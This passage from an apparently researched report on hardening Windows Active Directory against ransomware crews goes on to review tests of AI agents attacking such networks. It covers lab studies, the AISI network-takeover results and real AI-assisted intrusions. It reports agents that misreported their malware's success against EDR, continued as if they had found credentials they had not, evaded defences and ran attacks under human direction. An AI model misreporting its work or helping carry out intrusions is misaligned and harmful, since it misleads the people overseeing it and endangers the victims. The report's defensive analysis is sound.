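Installing the August 2020 fix on every domain controller stops the intruder from using Zerologon, so they have to go back to looking for credentials. The patch requires some testing and a restart, and Ostrel can restart its two domain controllers one at a time. But new flaws keep appearing, so the company has to keep patching. Microsoft (2025) lists unpatched flaws first among six threats to Active Directory and cites Verizon's estimate that known flaws account for roughly 20% of breaches.

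Kerberoasting fails if nobody can guess the service account's password. With a managed service account, Windows sets a 120-character password and changes it automatically. Where that isn't possible, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends a unique, unpredictable password of at least 30 characters. The intruder can still look for credentials in memory and in files, or for another service account that the company has overlooked. The main drawback of managed accounts is that some programs can't use them. The guide notes that even Microsoft's own System Center Configuration Manager doesn't fully support them. Microsoft's *What's new in Windows Server 2025* describes a newer type of managed account that replaces an existing service account, disables the old password and needs few changes to the application.

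During 2026 Microsoft also retired RC4, an old cipher that makes it easier to guess the password behind a ticket. Microsoft's *How to manage Kerberos KDC usage of RC4* (2026) gives the schedule. From January, updated domain controllers logged warnings when a service ticket still needed RC4. From April, they used AES, a stronger cipher, for accounts with no encryption setting of their own, but administrators could turn this off. In July Microsoft removed that option, as *Enforcement phase for Kerberos RC4 protections begins* (2026) announced.

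AES slows Kerberoasting but doesn't prevent it, so intruders might still crack Ostrel's short password from 2017 before long. Check Point Research found that quant, a member of The Gentlemen, had set up a server with a top-of-the-range graphics card to guess passwords on a large scale.

Administrators can still allow RC4 for one account or for the whole domain. If a domain already has a setting that explicitly allows it, Microsoft's updates leave that setting alone and only log a warning. Microsoft keeps these exceptions because some devices that don't run Windows may stop accepting logins after the change, and it says it has little insight into why. A company that has installed every update therefore still needs to check for exceptions.

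The Australian-led guide suggests spotting Kerberoasting among normal log entries by looking for one user who requests tickets for many services within a short time, and for requests that use RC4. RC4 requests will become a less useful sign as RC4 falls out of use. The guide also recommends decoy accounts. Nobody has a legitimate reason to request a ticket for one, so a single request is suspicious.

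The guide recommends keeping passwords in a password manager instead of spreadsheets and other files, and searching the network for readable passwords at least once a month. This work takes staff time and is never quite finished, because employees keep writing passwords down. I would still put it near the top of the list, since both Conti and The Gentlemen looked for stored passwords.

If each laptop has a different local administrator password, a hash stolen from one works only on that laptop. Windows includes a feature called LAPS that generates these passwords, changes them regularly and stores them in Active Directory. It costs little to run. However, a help-desk account that can read all the stored passwords is as useful to an intruder as a shared local administrator password.

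Ostrel should also look for older copies of such passwords. Windows once let administrators distribute them, encrypted, through a central policy, but the encryption key became public around 2012. Microsoft's 2014 patch stopped administrators from adding more but left the existing ones in place, where every user in the domain can read them. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, many organisations have still not removed them.

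Guessing passwords at a login prompt is easier to slow down than to prevent. The guide recommends locking accounts after at most five failures, which limits guesses per account but not how many accounts an intruder can try. The domain's built-in Administrator account needs an especially long password, because a lockout doesn't keep out someone who eventually guesses correctly. Recent versions of Windows also wait two seconds after each failed login to a file share. Microsoft calculates that 90,000 guesses would then take 50 hours instead of five minutes. The delay has no effect on offline guessing, so it doesn't protect svc-backup against Kerberoasting.

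### Administrators' credentials

Domain administrators can keep their credentials off ordinary machines by never logging in to those machines. The guide assigns accounts and machines to tiers. The top tier contains the domain controllers, the main certificate server, the backup servers and the accounts that administer them. Those accounts never log in to a machine in a lower tier. Ingrid would repair laptops with a lower-tier account, and an intruder who controlled every laptop at Ostrel would find no credentials in the laptops' memory that give access to a domain controller.

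Several methods in the Conti manual, including stealing credentials from memory, searching administrators' files and moving between laptops, depend on finding a privileged user's credentials on a poorly secured machine. Tiering is therefore the real measure closest to hardening the shared step in the invented example. The guide says tiering should make many techniques much harder and some impossible, but it gives no figures.

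Tiering would not fix an unpatched domain controller, a faulty certificate service or a service account with too many rights. It also fails where an older server has permission to act as any user who logs in to it, because that server keeps a copy of each user's ticket. If Ingrid logs in there, the intruder can take her ticket. The guide recommends removing this permission and marking administrators' accounts so that no server can act for them.

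Tiering probably takes more money and effort to run than any other measure in the table. It needs extra computers, a second account for each administrator and a change of habits. At a company with only one administrator, that person must also decide on every exception, usually when something has broken.

Windows has two protections for credentials in memory. LSA protection lets only trusted, signed code load into the part of Windows that handles logins. Credential Guard keeps domain password hashes and Kerberos tickets in an isolated area that even malware with administrator rights on the machine can't read. CISA's *Enable Credential Guard* (2025) recommends it to counter credential theft.

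Where Credential Guard runs, Mimikatz can't extract Ingrid's domain hash from a laptop's memory, but an intruder who controls the laptop can still record what she types. According to Microsoft's *Credential Guard overview*, it also doesn't protect local accounts' hashes or the password database on a domain controller, and Windows Pro doesn't support it. If Ostrel bought its laptops with Windows Pro, as many companies its size do, it can't use this measure. By default, administrators can disable Credential Guard remotely, so Microsoft recommends adding a lock in the machine's firmware to stop attackers from doing the same. Credential Guard also breaks programs that rely on some older login methods.

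### Connections between machines and relayed logins

Laptops rarely need to accept connections from other laptops. A firewall rule that blocks these connections would stop an intruder at Ostrel from using the shared local password to move from one laptop to another. But laptops have to reach the file server, and the IT department has to reach the laptops, so both paths would remain open. The rule causes little disruption once somebody has found the printers, support programs and odd arrangements between colleagues that relied on direct connections.

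An intruder who relays an NTLM login never learns the victim's password, so they can't derive the secret session key that the victim's own computer can derive from it. If the receiving server requires every later message to be signed with that key, the intruder can't use the login. For encrypted connections, channel binding provides similar protection by tying each login to the connection it was made for.

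Both measures protect only the servers that enforce them. A relayed login fails against Ostrel's domain controllers if they require signing, but may still work against a database server that doesn't. The Australian-led guide first recommends disabling NTLM altogether, with signing and channel binding where that isn't possible. Old equipment is again an obstacle. Some storage devices can't sign, and KBY Technologies' *KB5135557 NTLM Signing* reports that Microsoft's November 2026 update broke logins through some proxies and single sign-on products.

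### Edge devices, security software and remote support

If Ostrel's VPN gateway had required a second factor, the affiliate who bought the contractor's password could not have logged in with it alone. Deleting the contractor's account would also have blocked this login, and would have cost nothing. An intruder could still exploit a flaw in the gateway or persuade an employee to grant remote access. Requiring a second factor also means handing out phones or security keys and helping people who lose them.

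A second factor gives much less protection after the break-in. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that NTLM doesn't support one, so an intruder inside the network can try passwords directly against a domain controller. A company that requires a code from every employee at the VPN may have no such check between its laptops and its domain controllers.

Tamper protection lets only a central console, not each machine's administrator, switch off security software, so the scripts in the Conti manual would fail. The Gentlemen put much more effort into disabling security software than the manual describes. Check Point Research found them using misconfigurations and flawed drivers to interfere with it, so tamper protection makes this step harder but does not rule it out. An intruder can also work from a machine that has no security software. Tamper protection is cheap, but it adds nothing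 where the software only records threats without blocking them, as in Ireland.

A company can set Windows to run only remote-support programs on an approved list, which blocks AnyDesk unless the company uses it. Intruders can still keep access through ordinary Windows features, stolen VPN accounts or an approved program. The list needs constant maintenance because employees have legitimate reasons to install new software. It also gives defenders a clear warning, because an attempt to start an unapproved program on a server at night is hard to explain innocently.

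### Backups

Isolated backups stop the crew from destroying the victim's means of recovery, which is a large part of what the ransom pays for, but they don't stop an intruder from taking over the domain. The copies must be somewhere that no domain account can log in, and the storage must block anyone from changing or deleting them for a fixed period. Ostrel's backup server meets neither requirement.

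An isolated backup helps whichever route an intruder takes to domain administrator rights, including routes nobody has discovered yet. An intruder with full control of the domain can encrypt the live systems and delete the ordinary backups but can't reach the isolated copy. The intruder can still threaten to publish stolen files, though, and restoring hundreds of machines can take months, as it did in Ireland. The company needs extra storage and regular practice at restoring. It also has to restrict who can read a domain controller's backup, because it contains password hashes.

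### What Windows did by default in late 2026

Companies often leave settings as they find them, so default settings probably protect more networks than published advice does. Microsoft changed many defaults in 2025 and 2026.

| Protection | Default by early December 2026 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No RC4 in service tickets | On, for domain controllers with the July 2026 updates | Exceptions that administrators have set |
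| Credential Guard | On in Windows 11 22H2 and Server 2025 or later, with a suitable licence and hardware | Windows Pro, domain controllers, machines where somebody had disabled it |
| LSA protection | On in Windows 11 24H2 | Earlier versions |
| Signing for file sharing (SMB) | Required in Windows 11 24H2 Enterprise, Pro and Education | Windows Home, and perhaps connections to Server 2025 |
| Signing for directory queries (LDAP) | Required in new Server 2025 domains | Existing domains |
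| NTLM signing | Windows clients offer it | Servers still accept logins without it |
| NTLMv1, the oldest form of NTLM | Gone from Windows 11 24H2 and Server 2025 | Earlier versions |
| NTLM as a whole | Still on | Everyone who has not disabled it |

One Microsoft page says that Server 2025 requires signing for file sharing only on outbound connections, while another says it requires signing in both directions. If the first is right, a new file server may still accept a relayed login. Microsoft also says that Server 2025 has channel binding on by default, but the security news site teiss adds that this applies only if the client supports it. An administrator should check the actual setting in both cases.

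Microsoft's change to NTLM signing, described in *NTLM signing security improvements in Windows* (2026), began on 10 November 2026 and is still in progress. *Windows NTLM安全机制调整* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, explains that NTLM had two kinds of signing, one of which attached 16 bytes with no cryptographic protection. Some programs used that kind because they had not requested a stronger one. Windows clients now offer cryptographic signatures on all connections except anonymous ones, and servers will begin to require them in May 2027. Until then, the change reduces the risk of relay but does not remove the condition that makes it possible.

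Disabling NTLM entirely will take longer. Microsoft announced in *Advancing Windows security* (Gewida, 2026) that NTLM over the network will be off by default from the next major release of Windows Server, though administrators will be able to turn it back on. Windows Forum's *Windows NTLM Hardening in 2026* (2026) confirmed on 18 November that it was still on. Meanwhile, according to Microsoft's *Manage NTLMv1 changes and prevent network authentication issues in Windows* (2025), Windows machines without Credential Guard have by default blocked automatic logins that use leftover NTLMv1 cryptography since 13 October, which can interrupt some Wi-Fi and VPN connections. Microsoft's *Overview of NTLM auditing enhancements in Windows 11, version 24H2* records that the October updates also improved logging of NTLM use on Server 2019 and 2022. The logs don't block intruders, but administrators can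 use them to see what would break if they disabled NTLM.

How much of this protection Ostrel gets depends on the age of its machines. An update retired RC4 on every version back to Server 2012, so even an old domain controller gets that change if the company still receives updates. Credential Guard and required signing for file sharing are on by default only in newer versions of Windows. No default fixes the two most important faults at Ostrel, because Windows can't detect that svc-backup shouldn't be a domain administrator or that Ingrid shouldn't use her most powerful account to fix a laptop.

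### Whether crews would adapt

Crews adapt most clearly by changing their tools, and they replaced Cobalt Strike within a few years. In 2021 Cisco Talos advised defenders to watch for GMER by its digital fingerprint, which was easy because nobody had updated the program in years. A crew can get around that measure by using a different program.

Conditions are harder to replace. No program will guess a random 120-character password, or steal an administrator's credentials from a laptop the administrator has never used. The intruder has to find another route, so the value of a measure depends on how many routes remain. A new affiliate in 2021 with only the Conti manual might have had very few. Patched domain controllers, random service account passwords, different local passwords on each machine and separate machines for administrators would have blocked most of the ways to get credentials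 that analysts found in the manual. Passwords stored in files are the main exception.

Experienced crews know more routes than the manual describes, and new ones appear. NTLM relay and certificate abuse are missing from the published analyses of the manual, but The Gentlemen discussed both regularly. Microsoft expects persistent attackers to respond to Credential Guard with new techniques. A company that hardened its systems against the manual's procedures in 2021 and then stopped would have been exposed again by 2026.

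Some conditions, though, have almost no substitute. To encrypt a whole Windows network, a crew needs rights over most of its machines and a way to reach them. Ostrel can't abolish those rights, because Ingrid needs them too, but it can limit them to fewer accounts and use them in fewer places. To make recovery impossible, a crew has to reach every backup, and Ostrel can remove that condition completely by keeping at least one backup out of reach.

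The leaks contain little evidence of crews adapting to networks that had taken all these measures, most likely because crews could find enough victims that had not. The objection therefore has good support for tools, but much less for cases where several conditions disappear at once.

Crews can also look for easier victims, as The Gentlemen apparently did when they assessed targets. That would spare Ostrel, but the crew may attack another company instead. A crew could also only steal files, which doesn't require administrator rights. To prevent that, Ostrel would have to restrict who can open the finance and payroll folders and block large uploads to storage services it doesn't use.

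## Controlled tests of AI agents on Windows networks

Hardening that works against human crews works against AI agents only if the agents fail at the same steps. There are two plausible hypotheses about whether they do. The imitation hypothesis is that an agent repeats the procedures in manuals and in its training data, so whatever stops a novice affiliate also stops the agent. Under the substitution hypothesis, an agent tries every route it knows with little effort, so closing one only delays it.

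A simple experiment could show whether imitation or substitution better describes an agent's behavior. Researchers would run the agent 20 times on a copy of Ostrel's network, starting with the former contractor's login. If it became a domain administrator in 18 runs, always by guessing the svc-backup password, they would give that account a long random password and run the agent 20 more times. Imitation would be the better description if the agent then succeeded only once or twice. If it still succeeded 16 times, more slowly, by moving through the laptops or taking over the backup server, substitution would fit better. These two results correspond to the two intruders in the earlier calculation with three routes.

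The hypotheses can also be hard to tell apart. Public texts describe many routes, so an agent that imitated all of them in turn would look just like one that substitutes one route for another. Defenders need to know how many routes an agent uses without help and how soon it abandons a closed one.

No published test appears to have closed one route at a time and rerun an AI model against the same network, or to have given an agent a leaked manual such as Conti's. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from the methods agents chose, what they did after a failure, and how much a written plan helped.

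### The main tests on Active Directory

Two of the main studies used Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a free practice lab from the security company Orange Cyberdefense. It has five Windows servers in three domains and many deliberate faults.

Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, ran an assumed-breach test, in which the attacker starts inside the network. OpenAI's o1 planned the attacks and GPT-4o carried them out. The agent had a list of possible user names but no password. It took over at least one account in each of six two-hour runs, and five different accounts in all. Both o1 and GPT-4o date from 2024, so the results are mainly useful as a baseline.

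Happe and Cito (2026) explain how to repeat the work in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks? — RCR Report*. By then, the work covered five model configurations with six runs each. Four of these used GPT-4o alone, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, respectively. The report makes the results easier to check but does not independently confirm them, because the original researchers wrote it.

Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Adversary*, tested lateral movement for the Canadian AI Safety Institute on a Windows domain they had built. They used five newer models and three modes. The agent either received a fixed list of tasks from an expert, wrote its own list, or received only the goal and had to explore the network by itself. A separate copy of the same model judged whether each task was complete, and the researchers checked those verdicts by hand only for the runs with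 an expert plan.

In the most recent study, *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (October 2026), Dos Santos gave nine models an ordinary account in the GOAD lab and a program containing written playbooks for individual attacks. Three of the models, all versions of Claude Opus, also attempted the lab without the program.

### Which of the manual's steps the agents used

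When agents could choose their own methods, they mostly chose ones that are also in the Conti manual. In Happe and Cito's original runs, the most common tasks were guessing or cracking passwords (62 tasks), searching shared folders (43) and collecting Kerberos tickets (26). All three occurred in every run. The agent read scripts in shared folders and recognised a password in one, the kind of search Conti's writers recommended. It also looked for PrintNightmare.

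| Step | Happe and Cito, 2025 | Mamun and colleagues | Dos Santos, models without playbooks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Map the directory | Most runs | Attempted | All three models |
| Search files for passwords | Shared folders in every run | In the harder scenario | No separate figure |
| Take credentials from a machine | Attempted in half the runs | In the simpler scenario | No separate figure |
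| Kerberoasting | Every run | Not in the expert plans | All three models |
| Guess passwords | Every run | Only to open a locked archive | One model fully, two partly |
| Log in with a stolen hash | Never | In the simpler scenario | One model fully, one partly |
| Certificate abuse (not in published analyses of the manual) | Looked for faults | Not in the expert plans | Never tried |

The simpler scenario in Mamun and colleagues' study closely resembles the middle of the manual. The agent switches off the antivirus software, uses Mimikatz to take an administrator's password hash from memory, logs in with the hash, and reads a protected file. But the researchers chose those steps, so the overlap isn't evidence of which steps an agent would choose on its own.

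The unaided models in dos Santos's benchmark are better evidence of which techniques models favor. All three mapped the domain and completed Kerberoasting. None tried certificate abuse or attacked the trust between the lab's two groups of domains. Only the newest, Opus 4.8, attempted NTLM relay, and it did not finish. The techniques the models used were closer to those of Conti's affiliates in 2021 than to those of The Gentlemen in 2026.

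Dos Santos attributes this to the training data, which probably contains far more about Kerberoasting than about certificates. That may be true, but lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the older models in Happe and Cito's test did look for badly configured certificate services. A model may have learned a technique and still not use it at the right time.

These three studies cover the part of the manual between the first login and control of the domain. None of them had agents destroy backups, remove large amounts of data or encrypt a network.

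### What agents did when a method failed

Agents readily switched tools. When Happe and Cito ruled out a slow vulnerability scanner, their agent used a faster one. When a password-cracking program rejected its input, which happened in 94% of calls, the agent often tried another. About 36% of its commands were invalid, but it could usually correct them after reading the error message.

The agent was much slower to change routes. In every run, it set itself essentially the same task more than five times in a row. One of these tasks was cracking the password of a database service account, which was too strong to crack. The agent left an average of 6.5 promising leads per run unexplored. The strong password closed one route, and the agent also wasted part of its two hours trying to crack it. An agent with no deadline would lose less from this. The runs cost an average of about $23 each.

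Happe and Cito's 2026 report lists attacks that failed because of small mistakes. Some agents attacked the right kind of account but sent the request to the wrong domain's server. Others listed accounts whose descriptions contained passwords but missed the passwords. Defenders can't rely on these failures, since a slightly more careful agent would avoid them.

The newer models that Mamun and colleagues tested got stuck mostly on credentials. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 29 minutes on a single search for credentials, found none, and continued as if it had found them. It reused an old administrator password, which didn't work on the next machine, and the run ended. The researchers compare the agents to junior operators who need explicit instructions.

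The same study contains the clearest case of substitution. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote itself a list of 20 tasks and completed all but one, which was obtaining the administrator's credentials. The researchers had treated this step as necessary in the expert's plan, but the agent then reached the protected file another way, so reading the file did not depend on stealing those credentials. This was a single run, and the researchers report only the best run for each model and mode, so we can't tell how often agents recover like this.

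In dos Santos's benchmark, models without playbooks also got stuck. In the longest episode, the agent spent 47 turns on one NTLM relay attack, rewording a command that lacked a required setting. In the program with the playbooks, ordinary software, rather than the model, decided when to switch attacks. When the same kind of attack failed for Opus 4.6, the program started on another route and retried the first attack later, and the second attempt worked.

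### Whether a written plan helped

Mamun and colleagues compared the same models with and without an expert's plan. Each figure is the number of tasks completed out of the total in the best run for that case.

| Model | Simpler: expert plan | Simpler: own plan | Simpler: goal only | Harder: expert plan | Harder: own plan | Harder: goal only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9/9 | 10/20 | 16/20 | 6/10 | 4/20 | 10/20 |
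| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9/9 | 19/20 | 5/20 | 6/10 | 8/20 | 7/20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9/9 | 6/13 | 2/10 | 5/10 | 2/15 | 3/16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3/9 | 5/9 | 4/11 | 4/10 | 2/11 | 3/11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1/9 | 2/10 | No result | No result | No result | No result |

Three models completed the simpler scenario in 17 to 33 minutes when given the expert's plan. The best model given only the goal ran for more than three hours without reaching the protected file. The scores don't reflect this difference, because agents without an expert plan set their own tasks. Sonnet scored 16 out of 20 even though the four tasks it missed included getting the administrator's credentials and reaching the target.

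The plan helped less in the harder scenario, where the agent had to open a locked archive, reuse the password from it and then exploit a shared folder on the domain controller. No agent completed more than six of the ten tasks. So a correct plan is not enough if the agent can't reliably carry out the individual steps.

An expert plan is also more useful than a training manual, so the result probably overstates how much an agent would gain from a leaked manual. The people who wrote this plan had built the network and knew that an administrator's credentials were in the first machine's memory. Conti's writers could tell an affiliate to look for credentials in memory, but they couldn't know whether there would be any.

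The playbooks in dos Santos's benchmark are a closer match, because each explains a type of attack in general terms. All nine models covered 96–100% of the lab's 14 categories of technique when given the playbooks, compared with 21–54% for the three Opus models without them. The playbooks helped most with certificate abuse, NTLM relay and other attacks that the models had neglected without them. The fastest model, GPT-6 Astra, took over all three domains in just under two hours, and the slowest took about three hours. Model costs ranged from about $72 to $125 per engagement.

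The exact figures may not be reliable. Dos Santos wrote the tool and tested it on a lab whose faults were publicly known. The tool also checked the evidence for each finding and decided when to change routes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the written instructions. Some of the numbers conflict, too. The description of the experiment implies nine runs without playbooks, but the failure analysis gives 27. Opus 4.7 covers every category in one part of the paper and misses one in another. The gap between 54% and 96% is large enough that these errors probably don't reverse the result, but they make it hard to say how large the benefit is.

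*AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested six AI systems on a different set of simulated company networks, where they had to extend their control from a first foothold. The best system, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software, solved 31.7% of those tasks. More concrete hints raised this to 46.3%.

The results for unaided models fit the imitation hypothesis better than the substitution hypothesis. These models used a fairly narrow set of familiar methods, kept trying ones that had failed, and improved when given instructions. But if an agent can follow whatever instructions it receives, a crew can give it several sets, which makes the results less reassuring for defenders. Nine models with a collection of playbooks and a program for choosing among them behaved much like an intruder who tries every route. Whether an agent imitates or substitutes may depend more on what the attacker supplies than on the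 model.

### The newest models on simulated corporate networks

Governments have tested stronger models than most academic studies have. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploration to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

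AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported the first complete takeover by any model. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts in later testing. Claude Opus 5 finished in eight of ten, according to AISI findings from July that the blogger onyxdigital quotes in *It was in the system card*. Each result comes from only ten attempts, so part of the rise from three to eight could be luck.

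Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, are behind the best closed models. They matter because a crew can run them privately and remove their safeguards. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best of them, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a joint test by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, also performed significantly below the leading models on this network.

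A full-length run cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. The models also kept making progress as AISI allowed them more computation, up to the limit it tested. The substitution hypothesis assumes low cost and persistence, among other things.

The third assumption is that the agent changes routes, and these tests provide little evidence on it. AISI describes its networks as faults arranged into sequential chains. An agent that finishes has found and exploited a long series of weaknesses, which is impressive, but a very good imitator could do the same. AISI's published summaries report steps and milestones but don't break results down by technique, so we can't compare them closely with the Conti manual either. A test on the same network with one link repaired and a second path around it would be much more informative.

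### Tests that changed the defences

*Section 3*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's own report on Mythos Preview, says outside testers found that the model could take over small networks with outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. The manual depends on the same kinds of conditions. In a properly configured environment with current patches, the model found no new exploits. This fits the view that removing these conditions stops agents too, but the second test used an isolated environment, not a company network with hundreds of accounts. Failing to find a new flaw also doesn't rule out other ways in, such as a stolen password.

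Prinos and Brush (2026) came closer to the needed experiment in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*. They extended GOAD to eight machines, installed Microsoft's commercial EDR product, and let AI models choose its security policies between attacks. An automated penetration-testing product, sold by Prinos and Brush's employer, ran the multi-step attacks.

In early trials, the EDR product automatically blocked user accounts, isolated machines and stopped attempts to steal credentials and move between machines, so several attacks in a row produced almost no results. The researchers wanted to compare security policies, so they cleared the old alerts before each later attack to prevent this.

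Automatic containment is valuable because it works against many attack routes at once. An intruder who steals Ingrid's password from a laptop and one who forges a certificate in her name both need her account to keep working, so both fail if the security software blocks the account. Hospital A in Ireland did something similar by hand when it reset its passwords.

The trials probably make containment look stronger than it would be in a first attack, though. Alerts had accumulated from earlier runs, and the software already rated the machines as high-risk. An intruder at Ostrel would start on machines with no such history. The automatic component also behaved inconsistently in the tests, and its decision rules are secret, so another laboratory might get a different result. And a commercial testing product may react to containment differently from an AI model that can reason about why its account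 has stopped working.

Prinos and Brush name two earlier projects, from Dreadnode and from Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, that set AI attackers against AI defenders using open-source security software. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of work on agents and security, found a lack of studies on how agents adapt in real time to defences such as EDR. *AgentCyberRange* gives a hint of such adaptation, since its testers saw agents alter malicious files in ways that got past the defences on a machine, which is another example of tool substitution.

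Mamun and colleagues did have antivirus software on their network, but the expert's plan began by switching it off. In one run the agent needed four attempts to do this. With tamper protection on, that step should have failed, and the test could have shown whether the agent would then work around the software or repeat the same command until it ran out of budget.

### How far results from practice labs carry over

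GOAD is a lab for teaching people to attack Active Directory, so its designers put in as many faults as they could. An agent that takes over all three domains has shown that it can exploit those faults. We can't infer from this how common the faults are in company networks, or how the agent would do on a network with only one or two of them. The lab is also a poor place to study substitution, because an agent that fails at one attack can nearly always succeed at another.

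Public guides describe the faults and the attacks on them, and a model may have been trained on those guides. Happe and Cito looked for signs of this, such as an agent using a password it had not yet found, and saw none. Their check covered models from 2024. The guides have had more time to enter the training data of newer models, although the unaided Opus models still missed many of the documented attacks. A person can also design a tool to fit the lab. Dos Santos's playbooks cover the techniques that GOAD contains, so their near-complete coverage partly reflects that match.

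The tests seldom penalise agents for activity that defenders could detect. AISI's network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and there was no penalty for setting off alerts. In dos Santos's benchmark, unaided Opus 4.8 made four rounds of password guesses that would have locked accounts at a real company. Happe and Cito suggest using decoy accounts as an early warning, because their agent targeted the kinds of accounts that decoys imitate.

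The same success rate per attempt can lead to very different outcomes, depending on whether failed attempts can get the intruder caught. Suppose an agent takes over a network in 30% of attempts, as Mythos Preview first did, and that attempts are independent. If it can try ten times without consequences, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. If the network is monitored, as in the calculation with three routes, and each failed attempt has a 50% chance (an invented figure) of getting the intruder thrown out for good, the agent's chance of ever succeeding is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 46%, even with unlimited attempts. The main advantage of an agent that substitutes is that it can easily try again, which helps much less on a monitored network.

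Lab networks are also small and tidy. A network like that of Ireland's health service has far more machines, many of them old and some presumably unknown to its administrators. The clutter might confuse an agent, or it might offer more forgotten accounts and unpatched servers than a lab designer would think to include.

Some errors in these tests understate the agents' ability. Happe and Cito stopped each run after two hours, while the agents still had leads to follow. Mamun and colleagues gave each agent a single attempt per run on a tight budget, and repeated errors from the service hosting DeepSeek partly caused its poor result. AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. A crew that wanted to use an agent would have good reason to make that effort.

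## Intrusions that used AI: what they needed and where they failed

Researchers can learn some things from attacks on real organisations that practice labs don't show, because most of the victims had defenders, ordinary clutter and faults that nobody had planted. The published cases range from crew members asking a chatbot for help to an agent that carried out most of an extortion attack. The accounts often show what the attacker needed from the victim, what a person still had to decide, and where the attack failed.

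### Chatbots and an AI-built toolkit

Members of Black Basta and The Gentlemen used chatbots for coding, looking things up and negotiating, but also complained about the chatbots. People still carried out the intrusions. A chatbot might write a script that sorts thousands of stolen passwords, but the crew still needs one of those passwords to work. Such help saves a crew time without changing what it needs from a victim's network.

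Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes a more ambitious project from 2026, in which an attacker used AI to build a set of tools for working inside Windows networks. Sophos has linked the work to known ransomware and data-theft operations. The attacker tested malware against several EDR products, including Sophos' own. Sophos found the project because one test machine showed up as an odd device in a customer's account and set off alerts.

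One of the tools was a panel for mapping Active Directory automatically. It collected the results of finished tasks, chose the next step from a predefined set of actions, sent out the work and reassessed. It didn't use a language model for reasoning, so it could only switch to routes its makers had programmed.

The attacker used AI more directly to develop malware. Several agents worked in Cursor, a programming environment, and one of them, running Claude Opus 4.5, set the rules for the others. The agents had instructions to read articles by security researchers, extract the techniques and test them in the lab. A person reviewed the results and directed the next round. Conti's writers had also compiled much of their manual from public sources, but by hand.

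The agents produced nearly 80 modules. They first reported that most failed against the EDR products, and later that almost all succeeded. Sophos found that the recorded test output did not necessarily support the later reports, and could not explain the mismatch. The attacker may therefore have overestimated how well the tools worked. Even if the tools worked perfectly, they would weaken detection more than they would weaken the measures that remove an intruder's routes.

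### The FortiGate campaign

In early 2026 a less skilled attacker used AI to reach far more victims. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes how a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in more than 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February, about 15 a day. AWS's investigators could follow the campaign closely because the attacker had left plans, tools and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server.

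The devices' management pages were open to the internet and accepted weak or commonly reused passwords without a second factor. Restricting those pages to known addresses, or requiring a second factor, would have blocked this way in, and neither measure requires a patch from Fortinet. The investigators saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the devices.

The attacker copied each device's configuration, which contained a map of the network, administrator logins and VPN users' passwords in recoverable form. The Gentlemen shared the same kind of file. The attacker then connected through the VPN, as an employee would, and ran an AI-written program that looked for domain controllers and file-sharing machines and checked web services for known flaws.

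The attacker took control of Active Directory at several organisations and, in the confirmed cases, copied the complete password database. At least one victim's domain administrator password was either weak or the same as one in the firewall's configuration. The attacker also tried NTLM relay and logging in with stolen password hashes, and targeted backup servers, which often store powerful credentials. AWS considers this consistent with preparation for ransomware, but does not report that the attacker encrypted anything.

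At Ostrel Pumps, this attacker could have used the former contractor's reused password to get into the VPN. The backup server would have been an especially good target because it runs under a domain administrator account.

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services. One wrote tools and attack plans, and the other helped when the attacker was stuck inside a network. The plans included step-by-step instructions, time estimates and expected success rates, and they referred to academic research on AI agents for hacking. In one case, the attacker gave an AI service the complete internal layout of a victim's network, including working logins, and asked how to reach more systems. But a person still had to carry out the plans and make sense of the results.

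The AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled when a network differed from the plan. The attacker's notes record that attacks repeatedly failed because services had been patched, the necessary ports were closed or a flaw did not affect the version of Windows in use. In the final assessment of one confirmed victim, the attacker concluded that the key systems were "well-protected". AWS found that the attacker largely failed at anything beyond the most straightforward automated attacks, and moved on to easier targets when a network was hardened.

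These notes are unusually good evidence about hardening because the attacker wrote them for private use and had no reason to exaggerate the victims' defences. They also cover failed attempts, which incident statistics mostly leave out. They show that patches and closed ports stopped this attacker in particular cases, but not how often, and AWS doesn't say how many domains were compromised or how many networks resisted the attack. The figure of 600 devices can't be used to estimate either number, because some organisations owned several devices and the attacker may never have explored many of the networks behind them.

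### Agents working under human direction

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which AI agents carried out the attacks themselves, and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected the group in September 2025. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

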